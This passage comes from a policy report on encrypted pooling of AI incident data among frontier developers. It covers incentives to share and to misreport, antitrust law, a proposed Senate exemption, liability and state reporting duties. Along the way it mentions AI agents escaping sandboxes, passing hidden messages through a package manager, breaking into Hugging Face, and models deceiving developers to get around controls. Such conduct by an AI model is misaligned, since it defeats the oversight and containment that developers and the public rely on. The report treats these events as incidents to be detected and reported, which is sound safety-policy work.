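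There was little real evidence to test the model against, and the paper calls most of it anecdotal. It cites a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident. Fewer than 10% notified an information sharing and analysis center, one of the industry bodies the US government had encouraged for this purpose. These figures are consistent with free riding, but also with fear of embarrassment or with companies not having thought to notify anyone.

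### When helping a rival pays

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reach a more hopeful result by including customers. Two firms with similar products first choose how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Demand for Firm 1's product shifts by

t₁ − k × t₂ + d × s₂ × t₂ − g(s₁, s₂).

Here t is a firm's security spending, and s is the share of its security information that it reveals, from 0 to 1. k measures how many customers prefer a rival that spends more, and d measures how much confidence customers gain in a firm when its rival shares security information with it. The last term, g, is the demand a firm loses because news of its breaches may leak.

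Firm 1's own sharing, s₁, appears only in g, so it directly drives customers away. Firm 1 may share anyway, because its information makes Firm 2's product more attractive. Firm 2 can then charge more, which lets Firm 1 raise its own price. Weaker price competition helps most when the products are close substitutes, so Gal-Or and Ghose conclude that sharing is more valuable in more competitive industries. They also find that larger firms share more, and that more of either sharing or spending leads to more of the other as long as k is small. In Gordon's model, by contrast, shared information replaces a firm's own spending.

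The result depends on d. If d is negative, neither firm shares anything. For either firm to share, customers would have to know that a developer belongs to a pool and think better of its product because of it. This is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier of AI agents, but less so for someone choosing a chatbot.

Encryption can help here by lowering g. Information does leak from intermediaries. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list. CERT is a government-sponsored centre for reporting security problems. In January 2003 the security company NGSS cut ties with CERT, accusing it of passing NGSS's vulnerability reports to third parties, including potential competitors.

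### Data that improve the product

Incident records may also help a rival build a better or cheaper product. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, study this problem for training data. In their model, a firm with n data points has a production cost per unit of

a + b/n^β,

where a and b are constants and β is between 0 and 1. A low β means a hard learning task, on which extra data go on being useful for longer. Two firms share all their data only if both expect higher profits as a result.

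Whether both firms gain from pooling depends largely on how similar their amounts of data are. If they have equal amounts, both gain. If one has much more, it gains little from the other's data and lowers a competitor's costs. For the easiest task (β = 1) and firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, the paper's condition simplifies to a rule that the larger firm gains only if it has less than √(2/γ) times as much data as the smaller one. Here γ measures how similar the firms' products are. The limit is 3.2 times at γ = 0.2 and 1.6 times at γ = 0.8. For a harder task (β = 0.5), the limit at γ = 0.8 rises slightly, to 1.7 times.

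Tsoy and Konstantinov assume that the firms' data are of the same kind, that training costs nothing and that there are no legal obstacles. They leave out reputation and describe their contribution as mostly conceptual. They point out that competitors might refuse to train a model together even if they had no concerns about privacy. Encrypted pooling faces the same difficulty in Gordon's model, but for a different reason.

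The two papers on competing products reach opposite conclusions about product similarity. Greater similarity makes sharing more attractive in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, where sharing raises demand for the rival's product and the rival responds by charging more. It makes sharing less attractive in Tsoy and Konstantinov's model, where sharing lowers the rival's costs and the rival takes customers. A report that shows how to keep agents inside a sandbox could have either kind of effect, by making businesses more willing to buy agents from any developer or by letting a struggling competitor release its own agents sooner.

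Firms of different sizes might still agree to share data if they did not all receive the same amount. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) considers firms that compete on the accuracy of their models. Suppose two firms' models make a successful offer to 60% and 40% of the customers who visit them, and all the data together would raise the larger firm's rate by a quarter, to 75%. The smaller firm then receives just enough data to raise its own rate by a quarter, to 50%. Both firms make more sales, and neither gains an advantage over the other. The paper also shows that under such a contract a firm cannot gain by understating how much data it has. In tests on data from a hotel recommendation system, the gains were largest when the task was hard or the firms had similar amounts of data.

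Such a contract would suit safety information poorly because, by design, it would keep some warnings from the developer with the fewest records, which may be the one with the weakest monitoring. Under the contract, a large dataset also counts as an asset, but a large file of incidents may embarrass the developer that holds it.

### Deciding who learns first

Competitors may care as much about when they get a result as about the result itself. Azar, Goldwasser and Park (2016), in *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties*, propose giving participants results in sequence, each better than the last. Each participant publishes in turn and earns a reward based on how much it improves on the previous publication. The reward shrinks the later it publishes.

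Suppose two laboratories could each achieve a score of 2 alone and 6 with their combined data. If both received the full result at once, whoever published first would take all the credit. Under the proposal, the first laboratory receives a partial result worth 3 and publishes it. The second then receives the full result and earns the remaining 3. Even if each step of delay cuts the reward by 10%, they earn 2.7 and 2.4, more than either would have earned alone.

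The method needs a combined result that is worth more than the sum of what the participants could produce separately. This happened in genetics, where researchers who pooled patients' data raised the number of locations in the genome linked to schizophrenia from a handful to more than 100. The method fails for averages. In the paper's model, an average based on k observations earns a reward proportional to 1 − 1/k, so two firms with ten observations each could earn 0.9 each separately, but would have only 0.95 to divide between them if they pooled.

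By this measure, firms have little reason to pool their rates of sandbox escapes and more reason to search together for a common cause, since two pieces of evidence that are uninformative separately may explain a failure when combined. But the model understates the benefit of pooling rates, because it assumes that firms gain by being ahead of others, as in science. A developer that wants to know whether its escape rate is normal loses little if a rival already knows.

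Azar and colleagues also show how to do without a trusted organiser, by extending secure multiparty computation to deliver outputs in a set order with delays between them. One version gives each participant a time-lock puzzle, an encrypted result that takes a certain amount of computing to open. Participants later in the order get harder puzzles. The order holds only if the participants' computing power does not differ too much. A protocol can also ensure that if someone stops it early, only participants early in the order have received anything.

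For incident data, a short delay could give the affected developer time to repair a flaw before its competitors learn of it, but during a long delay other developers' agents might exploit the same flaw.

Reputation can also give firms some reason to join and report truthfully, without any cryptography. At a meeting in Fort Lauderdale in 2003, genomics researchers agreed to share data before publication and to let those who produced it publish the first analysis. Azar and colleagues attribute the agreement's success to a close-knit community in which reputation is key. Frontier developers are also few and know one another well, though they have more money at stake.

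### An example with two developers

The following example brings these considerations together. Developers A and B each have a report that would help the other. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year:

- Receiving the other's report saves a developer 6 in expected losses from accidents.
- Preparing its own report costs it 1.
- Letting the other read confidential details costs it 3. Encryption removes this cost completely, which is generous, since members can often work out one another's data from a published result.
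- If B has fewer accidents, A gains 2 when such accidents hurt the whole industry, through regulation or lost public trust. A loses 4 when B's accidents would have sent customers to A.

Unless A and B have an agreement, whether A receives B's report doesn't depend on whether A shares its own. The table therefore gives A's gain from sharing voluntarily and, separately, its gain from an exchange in which both firms share, compared with neither sharing.

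| Situation | Sharing voluntarily, unencrypted | Sharing voluntarily, encrypted | Exchange, unencrypted | Exchange, encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's accidents hurt everyone | −2 | +1 | +4 | +7 |
| B's accidents send customers to A | −8 | −5 | −2 | +1 |
| The same, and A's report helps B build a better model, which costs A another 3 | −11 | −8 | −5 | −2 |

When one developer's accident hurts the others too, a binding agreement is enough to get them to share data without encryption. Airlines are plausibly in this position, because a crash at one airline can frighten the others' passengers. Encryption still helps in such cases, because it makes sharing worthwhile even without an agreement.

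When accidents send customers to a competitor, encryption turns an exchange of reports that would leave the developers worse off into one that leaves them slightly better off. Each developer would still rather receive a report than send one, so they need a rule that only contributors get results. If A's report also reveals how to build a better model, A refuses even an encrypted exchange. If B gains what A loses by revealing this, B would gain 4 from the exchange and could in principle pay A to take part.

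Real incidents mix these effects. A leak of customers' files from one developer would probably benefit its competitors, while an AI-assisted attack that killed many people would bring restrictions on all of them. Lessons from incidents also differ in how much they would help a competitor. Knowing that agents could use Artifactory to pass messages is useful for safety, but competitors would learn almost nothing from it about how to train a model. A full account of the training that OpenAI thinks led to this behaviour might help a competitor build better teams of agents. Developers should therefore be most willing to pool lessons about severe dangers that have mundane fixes.

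The example also shows why an agreement to exchange reports is not enough. In the second situation, A gains 1 from an honest exchange under encryption. If A instead submits an empty report, it avoids the work of preparing a real one, B gets no safer, and A gains the full 6. A gains more by reporting honestly, 7 against 6, only when accidents hurt everyone.

### Adding ten and taking it away again

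A firm can also lie and still learn the correct answer. In the earlier sum, Firms A, B and C had 12, 7 and 30 incidents. If Firm A enters 22 instead of 12, the pool announces a total of 59, and Firm A subtracts the extra 10 to get the true total of 49. Its rivals, who believe the total is 59, may conclude that their own records are better than average and put off buying better monitoring.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, ask which functions give participants no incentive to tell this kind of lie. They assume that each participant wants first to learn the correct result and second to keep the others from learning it. Everyone sends an input to a trusted centre, which announces the result. The same lie works if a cryptographic protocol replaces the centre.

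For functions of yes-or-no inputs, they prove that truth-telling is an equilibrium unless the function is reversible or dominated. A function is reversible if some participant can always flip the result by flipping its own input. That participant can lie and then privately correct the result. An example is whether the number of yes answers is even. The sum has the same weakness, although their proof does not cover it. A function is dominated if some participant can have an input that settles the result by itself. A participant with that input already knows the answer, so it loses nothing by lying.

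An alarm that sounds if any member has had a model copy itself to an outside server is dominated, meaning that one member's input can determine the result. A developer that has had such an incident already knows the alarm should sound, so it can falsely answer no and leave the others uninformed. Matching has a similar problem, because a developer that has never seen a certain attacker knows there is no match. It can falsely claim to have seen the attacker and mislead a rival that has.

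| Published result | Can a firm lie and still know the truth? |
|---|---|
| Total or average | Yes, by undoing its own change |
| Whether any member had a certain incident | Yes, if it had one itself |
| Whether two lists share an entry | Yes, if the entry is not on its own list |
| Highest count | Yes, by entering 0 and comparing the result with its own count |
| Whether most members had a certain incident | No, with three or more members |
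| Median count | No, with three or more members |

Using the median discourages lying because a firm that lies may be unable to work out the true median. Suppose Firm A enters 22 instead of 12 and the pool announces a median of 22. Firm A then knows that one rival is below 22 and the other is above. The true median is 12 if the lower rival has 7, but 15 if that rival has 15, and Firm A can't tell which is the case.

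Small payments can make truthful reporting worthwhile for some of the weak functions. For the alarm, the pool could pay a little to any firm that reports the incident, but not enough for an unaffected firm to report falsely and lose the correct answer. Payments do not work for a reversible function if the firms' inputs are independent. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that suitable payments work for every yes-or-no function if the inputs are correlated, as incidents at developers with similar software probably are. The payment then depends on what the other firms report, and is a bet worth taking only for a firm that tells the truth.

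All of this assumes that firms care most about getting the correct answer, which is doubtful when the data is embarrassing. A developer that mainly wants to hide a bad year will understate its count whether the pool publishes a median or a total, and a small payment won't stop it. McGrew, Porter and Shoham extend the theory to participants who also want to hide their own inputs or learn those of others, which is closer to AI developers' situation.

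### Making false reports expensive

Encryption makes false entries harder to spot because nobody can see, for example, that a firm's figures have suddenly halved. Kantarcioglu and Jiang (2013), in *Incentive Compatible Privacy-preserving Data Analysis*, therefore look for analyses in which telling the truth is every participant's best choice. Xiao (2011), in *Is privacy compatible with truthfulness?*, argues that differential privacy lowers the risk of taking part but does not by itself give people a reason to tell the truth.

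The simplest remedy is to audit some entries and punish false ones. In the example with two developers, A gained 5 by sending an empty report. If auditors would catch this one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 50 to deter it. Developers could make audits easier by publishing a cryptographic commitment to their incident log every day. This would stop a firm from rewriting its log after learning of an audit, and a zero-knowledge proof could show that the number it entered matches the log. But strict checks on the log give staff a reason to write less in it. Evaluators who already work inside Anthropic and OpenAI would be better able to notice what staff leave out.

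Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, look for penalties that need no audit. In their basic model, firms pool their data to estimate an average, and each gains from its own accuracy and from its rivals' errors. As with the sum, a firm can correct the result for its own distortion, so it always gains by distorting a little more. No equilibrium exists in which all the distortions stay finite, so the firms learn nothing useful from one another.

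Their remedy is to fine each firm in proportion to the squared distance between its report and the average report, and to divide the fine among the others. With N firms, honesty becomes an equilibrium if the fine per unit of squared distance is more than

1 / ((N − 1)² − 1),

in the same units as the firms' rewards. This is 1/3 for three firms and only 1/24 for six. Honest firms expect to pay nothing on balance, and with at least three firms they can do better by joining than by staying out, provided they care enough about their own accuracy. In simulations in which participants jointly trained models on handwriting and on tweets, large enough fines made near-honesty the most profitable strategy.

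A second version works without money. The pool instead sends a less accurate result to any firm whose report looks suspicious. Dorner and colleagues later found that their proof also requires that firms want to use the result at least a little. They discovered this while using a language model to translate the paper into the proof-checking language Lean. A firm that ignores the shared result has nothing to lose from a less accurate one, so it can distort its reports without limit.

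These fines suit incident data badly. With counts of 12, 7 and 30, the average is 16.3 and the squared distances from it are about 19, 87 and 187, so Firm C would owe about ten times as much as Firm A for an honest report. The guarantee that honest firms pay nothing on balance applies before they know their own data, and a developer usually knows when it has had an unusually bad year. It could then reduce its fine by reporting a more ordinary number. The model largely rules out this strategy by assuming that firms know nothing about the true average beyond their own data. But the other firms most need the unusual reports, and an accurate report from OpenAI in June 2026 would probably have been an outlier.

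The fines also reveal the incident counts that the encryption was hiding. Anyone who knows the average and the rate can work out from Firm C's fine that its count differs from the average of 16.3 by 13.7. The count is therefore either 30 or 2.7, and it must be 30 because a count of incidents is a whole number.

Honest reporting is easier to reward when members can test what the pool produces. *Incentive Compatible Privacy-Preserving Distributed Classification* (Nix and Kantarciouglu, 2012) proposes payments that depend only on the quality of the jointly trained model, so nobody has to check the data behind it. Developers that trained a shared monitor could test it on staged escapes and pay each contributor according to how much its transcripts had improved detection. Invented or empty transcripts would earn little. Members couldn't test an incident count this way, because nobody knows the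 true total.

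## Antitrust, liability and reporting duties

Even a developer that expected to gain from an honest exchange of reports would need its lawyers' approval. The lawyers would want to know whether antitrust law lets competitors share the information and who could later use it against the company.

### Why competitors' lawyers are cautious

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust law of 1890, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any business agreement restrains someone, so courts apply two standards. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output are normally illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff only has to prove the agreement existed, whatever its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can then point to benefits,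 such as better products, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefits.

A pool of incident reports doesn't limit prices or output, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason and would probably find the pool lawful. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, lists sharing incidents and near misses as a useful form of collaboration. Felstead sees an agreement to pause development as the hard case, because it resembles a limit on output. But company lawyers also consider the burden of defending a lawsuit, even one the company would win. A rule-of-reason case can take years, customers and competitors can sue as well as the government, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses.

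The Supreme Court has also limited the use of safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids led to unsafe structures. The Court ruled that companies cannot defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Members of an incident pool would not need that argument, since they could say that the pool helps them make better products. The legal risk would arise if they reacted to a result together. If the pooled figures showed a jump in sandbox escapes and all six developers then postponed their next models, a plaintiff would suggest that they had agreed to do so, even if each had decided alone.

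Incident data can also contain commercial information. To calculate escapes per thousand test runs, developers have to add up their test runs, and the total indicates how much they are training. Rivals can learn something about when an unreleased model will be ready from a report about its failures.

Publishing only totals reduces this problem, but the US Department of Justice does not think it eliminates it. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) describes statements that the department filed in two lawsuits early in the year. Turkey producers had allegedly exchanged confidential price data through a benchmarking service, Agri Stats, and makers of frozen potato products had allegedly done the same through PotatoTrack. The department took no position on who should win, but argued that sharing aggregated figures about the past can still harm competition, and that competitors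 can be acting together even when a third party handles the exchange.

Incident counts are much less sensitive than turkey prices. Still, the main attraction of multiparty computation is that members see only the total, and the Justice Department's position is that sharing even a total can break the law.

### The old safety zone and its withdrawal

Antitrust lawyers once had a checklist for exchanges like this. It came from policy statements on health care, in which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said they would normally not challenge surveys that met certain conditions. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre that generally favours light regulation, sets out those conditions in comments to the government. The table applies them to six frontier developers that together have 90 incidents a year.

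| Condition | Would six developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| An independent third party collects the data | Not literally under multiparty computation, where nobody collects readable data |
| The data are more than three months old | Yes for an annual total, no for urgent warnings |
| At least five firms contribute | Yes, unless two drop out |
| No firm supplies more than 25% of the data | Only if their counts are fairly even |
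| The survey publishes only aggregated figures | Yes for counts, no for narratives |

The 25% limit is the hardest to meet. Six equal contributors would each supply 17%, but a firm exceeds the limit if it has more than a third as many incidents as the other five combined. With counts of 2, 3, 4, 20, 22 and 39, the firm with 39 supplies 43%. Figures for severe incidents would nearly always exceed the limit, because in a category with three or fewer incidents, any firm that had one supplies at least a third. The encrypted program could check the limit and withhold any figure that exceeds it, but the members could then infer that one of them accounts for more than a quarter of the incidents.

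In 2026, the age limit would have made a warning come too late. OpenAI's agents left their first message in the package manager on May 12 and broke into Hugging Face two months later, but data about the message would not have been old enough to share until after August 12.

An exchange outside the zone lost the presumption that the agencies would not challenge it, but it could still be legal. The zone was meant for hospitals' prices and costs. The agencies withdrew the health-care statements in 2023 and, in December 2024, their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. Those guidelines had a separate safe harbour for collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, a share the leading AI developers would have far exceeded.

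On February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into what should replace the general guidelines, and asked specifically about information sharing. ICLE recommends a safe harbour for data sharing of any size if an independent third party runs it, the data are aggregated or anonymised, participants exclude current prices and business plans, and others in the market can join on equal terms. The heads of both agencies have said that companies need clear rules. The agencies were still working on the replacement in the summer, and antitrust experts were still asking for guidance in November.

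Companies do not have to wait for general guidelines before forming a pool. They can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states how it views a particular plan. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a statute on joint research, guarantees qualifying ventures the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, although it excludes agreements that restrict output. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that these routes are too slow and formal for AI safety, because reviews often take months and researchers need to call one another at short notice. That is true of a newly discovered jailbreak, but it is less of a problem for an encrypted pool, whose members have to agree in writing on the data, the calculation and the recipients before they start, and could submit that agreement for review.

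### The proposed exemption

Congress has a broader solution before it. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, or S. 5105, would exempt some exchanges and agreements about AI risks from antitrust law. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It covers six kinds of risk:

- theft, distillation or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in a way that significantly threatens national security
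- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to monitor, contain or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these outcomes
- unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries

The fourth category would probably cover the escape of OpenAI's agents from their sandboxes. The bill defines a risk as the potential for such an outcome, so it should also cover near misses. It would not cover a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. A pool that counted all types of incident together would therefore be only partly protected.

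Companies would have to exchange the information in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, meaning that only an insubstantial part of what they do may serve another purpose. Recipients would also need reasonable internal controls against other uses. The exemption does not cover exchanges of price or cost information, which might exclude a pool modelled on MIT's SCRAM, because SCRAM collected data on what attacks had cost each firm.

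If someone sued, the companies would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that both were more likely than not. The exemption therefore gives them a defence but does not prevent a lawsuit. An encrypted pool would make this defence easier, because the approved program would be evidence of what the members had set out to learn, and a company that received only a total would have little other information to misuse.

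The bill also covers agreements to delay or limit the development or release of AI. Before acting on such an agreement, the companies would have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, naming the risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not have to give notice to pool incident data. The notice would be exempt from public disclosure. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the companies if they failed to prove their defence, or if their action was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

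The U.S. Senate record shows no action on the bill since its introduction. The companion bill, the U.S. House's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), went to the Judiciary Committee. Unless they pass first, both bills will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The annual defence bill was another route. Senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in it earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

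### Distillation as a test case

Supporters of the bill rely heavily on the threat of distillation, or training a model on a rival's answers. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Schiff, reports that Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Just Security cites testimony by Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, that US models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut that lead to between four and six months.

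Each developer sees only the accounts that target its own models, so developers have an obvious reason to share what they find. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to detect such campaigns, and that they had not discussed countermeasures at all.

But ICLE cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information through the Forum to detect distillation, though they were unsure how much the law allowed. The two accounts are consistent if the members exchanged signs of an attack but did not discuss a joint response, such as all refusing service to the same customers. In that case antitrust law limited the exchange without preventing it, and Just Security's claim that US companies are not collaborating to stop distillation is too strong. The article's writers disclose that their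 Law Reform Institute advised the bill's sponsors, so they have a stake in it, and Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from it.

Distillation is a good candidate for encrypted matching. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Private set intersection could compare account details and network origins without exposing ordinary customers. It would be less useful for patterns of behaviour, which rarely match exactly, and an attacker could defeat it by opening different accounts with each developer. Companies that discover a shared attacker would also still have to decide whether they are allowed to act together, which is the question Meserole raised.

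A bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on defending against distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

### Guidance, exemption or pretext

Most antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November did not want an antitrust exemption for agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes them anonymously. The most common view was that the rule of reason can already separate real safety work from collusion, but that guidance or prompt business review letters would help. One expert recalled a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can change a law. Experts who reject an exemption for such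 agreements might be more relaxed about pooling incident data.

Guidance describes what federal agencies intend to do, but Just Security points out that it does not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The agencies announced in April 2014 that antitrust law should not obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity information, but Congress still found it necessary to pass a law the following year.

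Other critics doubt the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* summarizes Hanley and Rao (2026) as calling the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is business slang for creating barriers that keep competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among the leading companies to slow down could also protect their lead and their prices.

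That objection has little force against a pool of incident counts, because the pool would not restrict anyone's product. OpenAI says it needs no waiver to coordinate with Anthropic and Google, and it may well be right about information sharing. S. 5105 covers both information sharing and coordinated delay, so opposition to the delay could hold up the sharing. Splitting them into separate bills would probably give incident sharing a better chance.

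### Immunity under the 2015 cybersecurity act

S. 5105 follows the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which offers some evidence of what legal protection can achieve. The 2015 act lets companies exchange defensive measures and cyber threat indicators, such as the addresses of malicious servers, without violating antitrust law. It goes further than the AI bill, and Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026* lists its protection from certain liability and its safeguards concerning disclosure, legal privilege and use by regulators.

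Congress set the act to expire after ten years and has since renewed it for months at a time. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, took effect again on November 12, and lapsed for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). The next extension ran to the end of September 2026. Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that the House then approved an extension to December 11, 2026, which President Trump was expected to sign.

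The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* had warned that private exchange of threat information "may collapse" without the act. When the act lapsed for six weeks in 2025, sharing continued, although companies had to reassess the risks, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). A security executive quoted by Alger (2026), in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*, said some organisations paused their programmes entirely until the protections returned. The lapse doesn't show what permanent repeal would do, because it was short and many companies expected Congress to renew the act. But it suggests that immunity matters a good deal to cautious companies and less to those that already find sharing useful.

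In the government's own exchange, by contrast, companies had immunity and sharing still declined. Automated Indicator Sharing, run by the Department of Homeland Security, passes threat indicators between computers at companies and agencies. The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that participation had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93% between 2020 and 2022. One reason was that a large federal contributor had stopped sharing because of security concerns. The programme also lacked a strategy for recruiting and keeping participants. An earlier report by the same office found that many indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them.

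These figures do not show that the act failed, because they leave out private industry groups, through which much threat information travels. Alger quotes one practitioner who credits laws like it with bringing the sharing of breaches and vulnerabilities into the open. The figures do show that companies with legal protection can still lose interest in a channel that gives them little they can use. Developers could lose interest in an exempt incident pool for the same reason if it published only noisy totals.

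### What encryption changes in court

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). What the company knew, and when, is central to such a case, and a plaintiff can demand the records that would show this.

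A court can still order a company to hand over those records, even if the company encrypts what it submits to the pool. If OpenAI had entered the first unintended internet access into an encrypted pool in June, its rivals would have learned nothing from the ciphertext, but OpenAI would still have had the logs, emails and incident form it used to prepare the entry. Having a lawyer run the investigation would protect communications with the lawyer but not the underlying facts.

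Joining a pool might create new evidence, because someone has to decide whether an odd event was an incident, how severe it was and what caused it. Without the pool, there might be only a log that nobody had interpreted. The pooled result could also be evidence. If a developer learns that its agents escape twice as often as the median and does nothing, a plaintiff can more easily build a case against it.

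Staying out also carries legal risk. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time. If a good incident pool existed, a plaintiff could similarly argue that a careful developer would have joined.

Encryption removes the central archive. A trusted intermediary that stores every developer's reports is a convenient target for a subpoena, and a lawsuit against one member could expose the reports of others. Under secret sharing, nobody holds a readable collection, so a plaintiff has to request records from each company separately. This is an advantage for firms whose own records contain little that would hurt them in the case.

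| Legal risk | 2015 cybersecurity act | S. 5105 | Encrypted pooling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust suit over the exchange | Exempts sharing of cyber threats | Gives a defence that the companies must prove | Reduces what rivals learn, but gives no exemption |
| Suit by someone the AI harmed | Protects the sharing, not the event behind it | No protection | No protection |
| Regulators using what a firm submits | Restricts it | No protection for shared incident data | They cannot read the entry, but can ask the firm for its records |

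Only a law could protect the reports themselves. In US health care, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps analyses that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organisation out of most lawsuits, but not patients' medical records. A similar rule for AI would protect a developer's explanation of what went wrong, but courts could still obtain the original logs. Legislators may be moving the other way. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

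### Mandatory reporting

Developers already have to report some incidents in California and the EU, whether or not they join a pool. Similar duties begin in New York and Illinois at the start of 2027.

| Law | In effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A report within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
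| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A report within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, and annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

These duties replace little of what a pool would do, because their thresholds are high. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or from loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. Most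 near misses would fall outside this definition. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so it could count only under the last category, and lawyers could argue about whether the agents had deceived anyone.

The reports also go to governments, not to competitors. California's Office of Emergency Services keeps them confidential and will publish anonymised, aggregated summaries every year from 2027. Because there are so few frontier developers, an incident in those summaries may be easy to trace to its developer once journalists have written about it, as in a small pool.

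The laws are more helpful for their definitions, as the Basel II rules were for banks that pool data on their losses. AI developers in a pool could adopt California's categories for severe cases and the European code's distinctions between kinds of harm. They would still have to write their own definitions for near misses, which provide most of the early warnings.

Whether reporting duties discourage pooling depends on what members learn from the pool. The Frontier Model Forum has argued that companies will hold back if sharing can trigger a report to an authority. With encrypted matching, for example, two developers might compare unexplained log entries and learn that agents at both companies exploited the same flaw. Each would then have reason to suspect a loss of control, and the 72-hour or 15-day reporting period might begin. A company's lawyer could therefore advise against running the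 comparison. An annual total creates less of a problem, because a company learns little from it about any particular event. Lawmakers could remove much of this deterrent by giving developers extra time to investigate incidents they discover through a pool.

Mandatory reporting may also make pooling less work and encourage firms to contribute honestly. A developer that has already investigated a serious incident for California has done most of the work of preparing an entry. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company would risk a penalty if it told the state one thing and its competitors another. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will examine large developers every year. If the audits covered incident logs, auditors could check that the number a company entered into an encrypted pool matched its own records,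 without showing those records to a rival.
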